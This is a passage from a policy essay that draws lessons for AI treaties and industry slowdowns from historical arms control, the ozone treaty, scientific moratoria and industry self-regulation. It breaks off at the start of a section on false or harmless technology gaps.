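The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons but never succeeded. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans feared that Soviet satellites hid weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems. By then, both countries used satellites for many purposes besides nuclear war, including navigation and commercial communications.

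#### The scanner at the factory gate

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that this would also let Soviet inspectors into American plants working on stealth technology. Officials called the proposal "Fruit Loops" because the Soviets could have inspected the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA advised giving up on-site inspections altogether.

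One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could then tell whether a missile was banned without learning how the permitted one worked. The treaty gave inspectors continuous access to the gates of only one factory in each country, along with shorter inspections of other declared sites. The Americans knew that some cheating might go undetected but thought the risk acceptable.

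Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would embarrass the army but hardly help the Americans in a war. Coe and Vaynman count this as a reassessment of the security risk. It could equally count as a change of leadership and policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who might have wanted a deal whatever the scanner could do. Still, the scanner is the most useful precedent here for AI, because it let inspectors check one thing while revealing very little else.

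### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Inspection would have been hard in any case because, as Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold valuable commercial secrets.

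In 1991, the US government knew that the Soviet programme involved cheating on a massive scale, but it still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to keep its own biodefence work secret, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Later talks on inspections also failed, partly over commercial confidentiality and export controls.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have watched members destroy their declared stocks, and they also visit chemical factories. Chemicals are as common in industry as germs are in biotechnology, but armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors could therefore learn little about the rest of an army. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

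Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site they suspect, but none ever has, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Perhaps the threat deters cheating, or perhaps governments do not want to face such demands themselves. In 1984, the US Defense Secretary's office wanted a right of unimpeded access to all government facilities. The intelligence agencies, the State Department and the military chiefs objected that any country could then get into unrelated secret sites by lodging a complaint. An AI treaty could also grant strong inspection rights that no government uses.

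### A bargain between leaders and followers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, though they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for the right to civilian nuclear power and help with it. Stafford and Trager based their model of a leader that compensates a follower with technology on this exchange.

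The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so the treaty would have been of little use without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think countries let them in because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

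The two superpowers also wanted the treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes their arms control as partly a way to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Hatz's review includes a related argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, which gave them a shared interest in keeping everyone else out.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq came close to building a bomb while it was a member. Still, dozens of industrial countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, though American protection and pressure may explain as much of that as the treaty does. The treaty's nuclear-armed members promised to pursue disarmament, but for more than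 15 years they have made no progress on it and have been improving their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

An exchange of this kind for AI might suit countries that want good models but have no hope of building the best ones. It suits China less, because China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1968 than to West Germany's. A treaty modelled on this one would therefore be for Washington and Beijing to offer other countries after reaching their own agreement.

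### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits during negotiations on a replacement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of agreement that included China. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

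Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time on 19 November, in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this "woefully insufficient" and points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. As of December 2026, there were no negotiations on limits.

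The United States and Russia know how to count warheads and inspect missile bases, yet they let the limits on their arsenals lapse. Good verification does not produce an agreement by itself, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the same governments will agree on AI. Part of the difficulty is that China has far fewer warheads than either country, and Vaynman and Volpe thought in 2023 that it would not consider limits until it caught up.

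NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on the violations it finds because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, the formula above is too optimistic, because it assumes that a cheat who gets caught loses the benefits of the deal at once. A slow response may do little harm when the agreement covers missiles, but if AI is improving itself, a government that hesitates for months might respond too late.

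### Conditions for success

People who propose AI treaties often name conditions that helped earlier treaties. The table compares nine cases on six of these conditions. "Side benefits" means benefits other than mutual restraint, such as help with nuclear power. Some entries are debatable.

| Case | Few parties | Visible objects | Rough parity | Shared shock | Low military value | Side benefits | Worked? |
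|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | For 14 years |
| Baruch Plan | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1964 freeze | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Few | No |
| SALT I | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
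| Anti-satellite talks | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | For three decades |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The results fit best with how visible the weapons were. The agreements on battleships and missile silos, which were easy to see, worked, while the efforts to limit biological and anti-satellite weapons, which were not, failed. For weapons between these extremes, success depended on finding inspections that both sides could tolerate.

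Having few parties makes negotiation simpler, but the freeze and the anti-satellite talks still failed. Of the seven treaties in the first table, only the three with nearly universal membership are still in force, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one of them. A shared shock seems to get governments to negotiate, but it doesn't ensure that they agree. The atomic bombings led to the Baruch Plan, which failed, and the Cuban missile crisis was followed within two years by both a partial test ban and a failed freeze. A serious AI accident might therefore not produce a treaty, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that in 1946 great powers seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

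Parity helped the superpowers reach agreements but is not essential. Japan accepted three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and most countries agreed to have no nuclear weapons. In both cases the weaker side got something in return. The Baruch Plan also offered shared nuclear energy, but for the Soviet Union this did not make up for a lasting American advantage.

Low military value matters less to the success of arms agreements than is often assumed. Rival states agreed to limit battleships, the most prestigious weapons of their time, and SALT I limited missiles that could have destroyed both the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it saw little use for them, but the Soviet Union evidently disagreed. A weapon's value to the side that is tempted to cheat matters more than its average value to the two sides.

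Governments also tend to have several motives at once. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) identifies three, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all of them in the American negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Governments could likewise sign an AI agreement for different reasons, without sharing a fear of losing control. One might want to save money and another to limit its rival in the area where that rival is strongest.

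### The cases that are missing

Nine cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. Governments seldom negotiate about weapons they have no hope of checking, so a list of treaties makes agreement look easier than it is. Coe and Vaynman include failures, but they still chose which cases to study. They note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not show that fear of inspections caused that spending.

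Vaynman and Volpe try to avoid this bias by covering every technology modern states have armed themselves with. They count 24 technologies, which yield 29 cases because some changed over time. They sort the cases by whether military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, and by whether the technology has narrow uses or is used throughout the economy and armed forces.

| | Narrow uses | Uses almost everywhere |
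|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970; agreements on both | 16 cases, such as warships and artillery; many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology; agreements on three | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons; one agreement, on biological weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The pattern is striking, but they already knew how the negotiations had turned out when they sorted the technologies into boxes, and some boxes contain very few cases. In several cases, such as early firearms, governments had little interest in an agreement anyway.

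### Is AI like a battleship or a germ?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". The same model can plan a delivery route or an air raid, and an inspector would have to look inside it to find out which. Since AI will spread through both the economy and the armed forces, such an inspection could reveal many other secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customs officers cannot detect chips as they can uranium, because chips are not radioactive.

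This is a strong argument against a treaty on military uses of AI. It is weaker against a treaty on frontier training, because negotiators can choose what to limit. SALT I limited silos because nobody could count missiles from space, and inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty track uranium and plutonium because they cannot inspect what physicists know. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with an enormous power supply, so monitoring it would be more like monitoring a shipyard than a fermenter. Vaynman and Volpe's data also provide less evidence about AI than their conclusion implies. Their dataset excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI itself as an enabling technology.

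Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with certain preparations, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than the nuclear problems governments have already managed. Nuclear inspectors, too, have had to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track equipment with peaceful uses across whole countries. Baker concedes that governments may be less willing to pay for verification while AI risks remain a low priority.

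Daley places large-scale computing between the two extremes. The building is visible, but the same chips may serve a laboratory, paying customers and an intelligence agency, so their usage records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power. An inspecting country with better AI could detect more cheating in those records, but could also extract more secrets from them. The inspected country might then hand over less, which would increase suspicion and lead to demands for more access. The INF scanner avoided this problem because it reported so little, and engineers have not yet shown that its AI equivalent would withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

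One problem that nuclear history does not solve, even with perfect inspection, is that an AI agreement would forbid something valuable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming only uses up resources, so both sides gain by stopping, but companies also use frontier models to cure diseases and make money. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar case from the 1920s, when the great powers could have verified limits on mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, but would have had to give up cars and lorries. Similarly, a halt to all large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but it would also give up the benefits of the safe ones.

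The other problem is that a lead in AI might be decisive. After the 1960s, neither superpower could win a nuclear war by building more missiles, which made limits easier to accept. Daley thinks an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint, since the leader would have little reason to let its rival monitor it. If the lead is temporary, as many critics of racing believe, each country might value early warning of what the other is doing, and the two could agree to declare large training runs without limiting them. This would not slow the race, but it would give both governments practice at inspecting each other.

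As another alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use AI but not how they develop it. Everyone could see a violation such as a cyberattack on a power grid, while checking the model behind it would require inspectors. But other states could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a late response would be useless against a system that nobody could switch off.

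Technical work on monitoring can begin before governments are ready to negotiate an agreement. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing ways to detect underground explosions, and the negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later used much of the group's work. Daley recommends something similar for AI, with laboratories and security experts from several countries testing what each monitoring method can detect and what sensitive information it would reveal. They would have to work far faster than the seismologists did, and a limit on compute may be out of date within a few years.

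## Restraint in civilian technology and science

Companies and scientists have sometimes held back from profitable or promising work. Most of them, unlike rival states, answer to a government that can punish cheating, so their restraint is more relevant to a slowdown among American AI companies than to a deal with China. The main exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement between states under which almost every country eventually gave up chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

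### The ozone treaty and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile lobbied against regulation.

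Consumer brands began dropping CFCs from aerosols in 1975, and the US government then banned most aerosol uses of them. European governments rejected the American approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that the ban cost DuPont and other American producers 20% of the world market. Critics of a unilateral AI slowdown fear the same kind of loss. The CFC loss also gave American producers a reason to want one rule for everyone.

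In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery alarmed the public, though the cause was still in dispute. The environmental group NRDC had also sued the US government and won a settlement requiring it to decide whether to limit domestic production, according to the group's own account, *Clean Air Warrior*. DuPont's managers expected strict American rules that foreign competitors would escape, and in September 1986 the company supported an international limit.

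DuPont also expected to make money. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them, so profit margins would be higher. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal and plentiful, but a worldwide limit would leave them little choice. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Karpf complains that Anthropic stands to gain from the slowdown it proposes. The same complaint would have applied to DuPont, but DuPont's self-interest probably made its support more reliable.

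According to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000), substitutes were not ready when the treaty was negotiated, contrary to the common belief that they made it easy. DuPont had identified some replacements in the 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped the research around 1980. It resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and competitive substitutes for some uses were on sale within a few years. AI companies might likewise put more into safety research if they expected a law to require results. But DuPont's chemists already had candidate compounds, whereas nobody has a method of controlling superintelligence, even an expensive one.

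The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments also moved quickly, because an unusual rule lets a two-thirds majority of members bring forward a deadline for all of them, including those that voted against. The change takes effect six months after formal notice, without new ratification. Governments used this rule to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 1996. An AI agreement would need a similar way to tighten its limits, because better algorithms steadily make a fixed limit on compute less effective.

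#### Keeping everyone in

*Article 4* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme, also required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The ban could later extend to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members were exempt if they could show they were meeting the treaty's limits. A country could therefore gain little by staying out to attract CFC factories.

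Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted refrigerators. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year got a longer timetable, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for the change. Much of the money buys equipment and expertise from companies in rich countries, so those companies also have a stake in the treaty. In 2025 the fund approved 286 projects worth about $138 million, according to its summary of the year, *2025* (2025). The protocol now has 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

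The United States taxed CFCs heavily to speed up the switch away from them, which made smuggling profitable. At some American ports in the 1990s, only narcotics smuggling was worth more. DeSombre cites an industry estimate that up to 20% of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. She expected the problem to fade as old car air conditioners wore out. Later, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in one banned gas, CFC-11, and many clues pointed to factories in China, according to The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol*. They could detect it because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and reach instruments in other countries, whereas a secret AI training run emits nothing so distinctive.

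The treaty's combination of trade limits, money and extra time is a good model for bringing in countries that will never lead in AI, but it fits China less well. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator and a barely profitable business for DuPont, whereas both governments see frontier AI as a source of power, and neither can buy a substitute for it.

### Scientists who stopped

Scientists have paused research before anyone was hurt, and usually with no treaty. The table compares four cases.

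| Restraint | What it covered | How long it held | Who left it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Nobody known | Safety guidelines |
| Bird flu | Making the virus spread more easily | January 2012 to January 2013, longer in some countries | Nobody known | The researchers ended it where rules were settled and told colleagues elsewhere, including in the US, to wait |
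| Gain of function | US funding for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | The government exempted about half the projects | A new review process |
| Heritable gene editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Since 2015 | He Jiankui, in 2018 | Still in place |

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend the experiments it thought most dangerous. These involved animal tumour viruses and bacteria with added drug resistance or toxicity, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and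 agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. In 1976, the US government made similar rules a condition of its research grants.

Scientists gave up little under the moratorium, which lasted seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and ended with a conference. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants. There was also no industry yet, although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and the company Genentech was founded to exploit it in 1976. A call to stop might have been less successful two years later. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, summarizes a report by the researcher Katja Grace as saying that the feared dangers turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known that. Opponents of an AI pause can cite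 this as a false alarm, but finding that out was worth a seven-month delay.

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn what might cause a pandemic. After two teams did this with bird flu, 39 researchers announced in January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more time to write rules, and it continued in countries that had not settled theirs, including the United States. In 2014, accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories led the White House to stop funding gain-of-function research on three kinds of virus. The funding pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later let 10 of them continue.

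The funding pause was easy to enforce because the government could withhold money. It did not bind foreign laboratories, and the government only asked private funders to join. Officials let a US-funded project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan continue because they judged that it fell outside the pause's definition, and critics still dispute that judgement. A pause on "dangerous" AI research would produce similar arguments, with far more money at stake.

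Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until it was safe and had broad public support, but the declaration set no penalties. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, which made the limit less clear. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not alerted the authorities.

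After He's announcement, governments began enforcing a restraint that had relied on scientific opinion. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2019, a group of prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium. By 2025, nobody was known to have followed He, though some American start-ups had begun raising money to develop the technique. The norm survived one defector, partly because other scientists had nothing to gain by copying him. In an AI race, by contrast, a defector's success would put pressure on everyone else to follow.

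### Reactor operators who inspect each other

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged the reputation of every American reactor. Within nine months, the companies that ran them had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site every couple of years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how they compare with their peers.

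The ratings matter because they affect operators' insurance. An American operator must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. A single company, which the utilities own jointly, provides essentially all of this cover, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The commentator Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Operators also share the cost of a very large accident at any American plant, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants.

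Safer operation also saves money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A 1998 MIT study found that INPO's work had led to fewer such shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made American reactors, because there are no American utilities outside it for comparison and the government tightened its own rules after 1979. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that Nieh worked at INPO on loan from a utility before joining the commission, so Nieh has inside knowledge but is not a neutral judge.

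INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers to the industry. Of nine companies in a government programme to start up new kinds of reactor quickly, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said that they might join later or that it was too early to commit. Most have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings and may see INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut its own inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. But that culture developed under strict regulation and may not last if the NRC relaxes its oversight.

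### Chemical companies that graded themselves

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and turned the public against chemical companies in general. In 1989 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to follow. The rules required a company to reduce its waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for failing to follow the practices.

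King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme worked. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. For each plant, they added up the emissions of 246 toxic substances, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and type. This let them compare members with non-members without penalising companies for being large or making something inherently dirty.

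Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they then improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were cleaning up, but there was no sign that the programme made them do it faster. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership to look responsible without making the effort.

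The pledge still seems to have helped the companies. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* finds that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its new institution. A pledge can calm the public before it changes what anyone does, so governments should be wary of treating its popularity as evidence that it works.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though a second method gives only about 0.7 per 100 plants. Companies may have followed the advice that served their own interests, since an explosion destroys their own equipment while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies might similarly share methods for stopping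 a model from deleting customers' files, yet do little about risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

King and Lenox thought that informed outsiders with the power to punish might solve the problem. From 2005, the association made members hire outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. One reason may be that the standards no longer demanded much. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of the programme went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87% in 1988. An AI audit would have the same weakness if it checked only whether a company followed its own policy.

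### Examiners who work inside banks

Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble the government examiners who work full-time inside large American banks. The largest banks have hundreds of examiners each, according to the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group that considers the system burdensome. Examiners can see confidential records and talk to staff, and their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour.

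Supervision seems to work better when examiners are on site. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), from a conference on bank regulation, summarises research in which on-site examinations and physical closeness made supervisors' ratings more informative. The clearest evidence comes from 1983, when a regulator of savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its examiners quit. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* reports that the institutions they had supervised then took more risks, and that about 24 more failed than otherwise would have, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. The written rules had not changed, so the examiners must have been limiting risk in ways that the rules alone did not.

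The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. An examiner who spends years in one bank may make friends there or hope for a job. FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs* describes how banks can exploit these relationships to soften an examination. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, notes that weak supervision contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and that some analyses name capture as a possible cause. This is far from proof, and some scholars argue that banks hire former examiners to manage risk better.

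The usual remedies are to rotate examiners between banks and to review the work of those who leave for the industry. In 2020, the GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the main bank regulators, did not collect information about where its departing staff were going. If a large agency that supervises more than 3,000 banks neglects this, a small AI evaluation group could easily do the same. Rotation would also be harder in AI because there are few frontier companies and few people qualified to assess them, and many of those people have friends or former colleagues at the companies. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also withdraw the invitation, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

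### Why some pledges lasted

The strongest examples of restraint had a government behind them. DuPont expected American regulation, and INPO has twice passed its concerns about a plant to the NRC, which ordered one shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had nothing comparable behind its codes. When a White House commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

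Those who held back also lost little by doing so. The scientists who paused gene-splicing experiments lost a few months, and DuPont had something else to sell. Nuclear utilities rarely compete for the same customers, so one can teach another how to run a reactor without losing business. Frontier AI companies sell very similar products to the same customers, which makes INPO a less promising model for them than it first appears. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would spend their compute on serving customers instead of on new research, which would at least leave them with an income.

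People must also be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Anyone with the figures can check the promise "Halve production by 1999", while "ongoing reduction of wastes" fits almost any behaviour. A promise to develop AI responsibly is similarly hard to check. A promise to wait nine months before using a new model for research is easier to check, provided that someone outside the company can see when training ended and what the model is doing.

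A pause is easier to accept when people know what will end it. Berg's group tied its moratorium to the Asilomar conference, which produced rules for the research, so scientists who wanted to resume had a reason to help write them. The gain-of-function pause lasted five times as long as that moratorium, largely because officials had to invent the review process after it began. AI companies and governments could avoid some of that delay by agreeing in advance which safety results would allow training to restart.

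## What it has cost to be late

Some countries have suffered heavily from getting a powerful technology late, as most people who oppose a slowdown assume a latecomer will. Others lost nothing by being late, and a few raced to close gaps that did not exist.

### Inventing first and spreading widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise more by using general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them. These technologies, such as electricity and computing, can improve almost every industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the most productive economy as machine tools spread through its factories.

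Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but Japan never overtook the United States. The usual theory, that leading the newest industries makes a country powerful, predicted that it would. Japan's output per person peaked in the early 1990s at about 85% of the American level, and its whole economy at 71%. But computers spread faster and further through American offices, shops and banks than through Japanese ones. American productivity boomed in the 1990s, and Japan fell back. Ding gives much of the credit to American universities, which trained many people to apply computing as well as a few to advance it.

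*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests this account in a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan never had much chance because its population was so much smaller, and blames its later stagnation on complacency and a refusal to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that power depends on an economy's size and efficiency together, and that Japan at its peak was closer to the United States than China is now. His reply answers the point about population, but it does not show that slow computerisation held Japan back, rather than bad policy or the property crash of the early 1990s.

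Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. This is less of a problem for AI, which people already use in programming, medicine and customer service. Drezner also complains that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than any politician plans for. But that delay gives followers plenty of time to catch up. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. If AI agents can install themselves and do the work without anyone being retrained, the delay could be much shorter. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether this makes AI a special case. Ding's evidence concerns productivity, so it is a poor guide to whether a sudden military advantage would matter.

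Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because China trails in software training and its ordinary companies use digital technology less. This complicates the common view that China is the country more focused on applications. If Ding is right, the United States could slow its frontier research and keep much of its economic advantage, as long as American companies kept adopting existing models.

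### The advantages of coming second

In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron explained that latecomers can grow faster than pioneers because they can borrow technology that others paid to develop and start with the newest equipment while the pioneers are still using the old. German blast furnaces soon surpassed British ones. By the early twentieth century, furnaces in southern Russia, which was poorer still, were becoming better equipped than those in Germany.

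Borrowing took effort, however. British industry had grown largely on private savings, which Germany and Russia lacked. German industry relied on big investment banks instead, and Russian industry on the state, which taxed peasants heavily to fund it. Many other poor countries found no substitute and stayed poor.

Chinese AI companies look like successful latecomers in Gerschenkron's sense. They make up for having fewer chips partly with efficiency and partly with distillation. A follower also avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments. But it can keep borrowing only while it has access to the leader's methods or models, so secrecy and export controls matter a lot to it.

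### When lateness was a disaster

China's defeats in the nineteenth century are the standard warning against falling behind. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain used steamships to tow its sailing warships up Chinese rivers and attack towns that had been safe from enemy navies. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to foreign trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace in 1860, and in 1895 China lost Taiwan to Japan.

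China had invented gunpowder, so being first had not protected it. Buying the latest weapons was not enough either. In 1894 the Chinese navy had two German-built battleships that were larger than anything in the Japanese fleet, but it was short of shells and had a divided command. Japan had been just as exposed in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. It rebuilt its government, schools and army, and about forty years later it defeated China. The two countries differed in how well they absorbed foreign technology, which fits Ding's theory better than a rule that the first to invent wins.

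China's AI companies are months behind their American rivals, a much smaller gap than the decades by which China once trailed Britain. The comparison is alarming only if AI can produce decades of progress in those months.

### Gaps that were false or harmless

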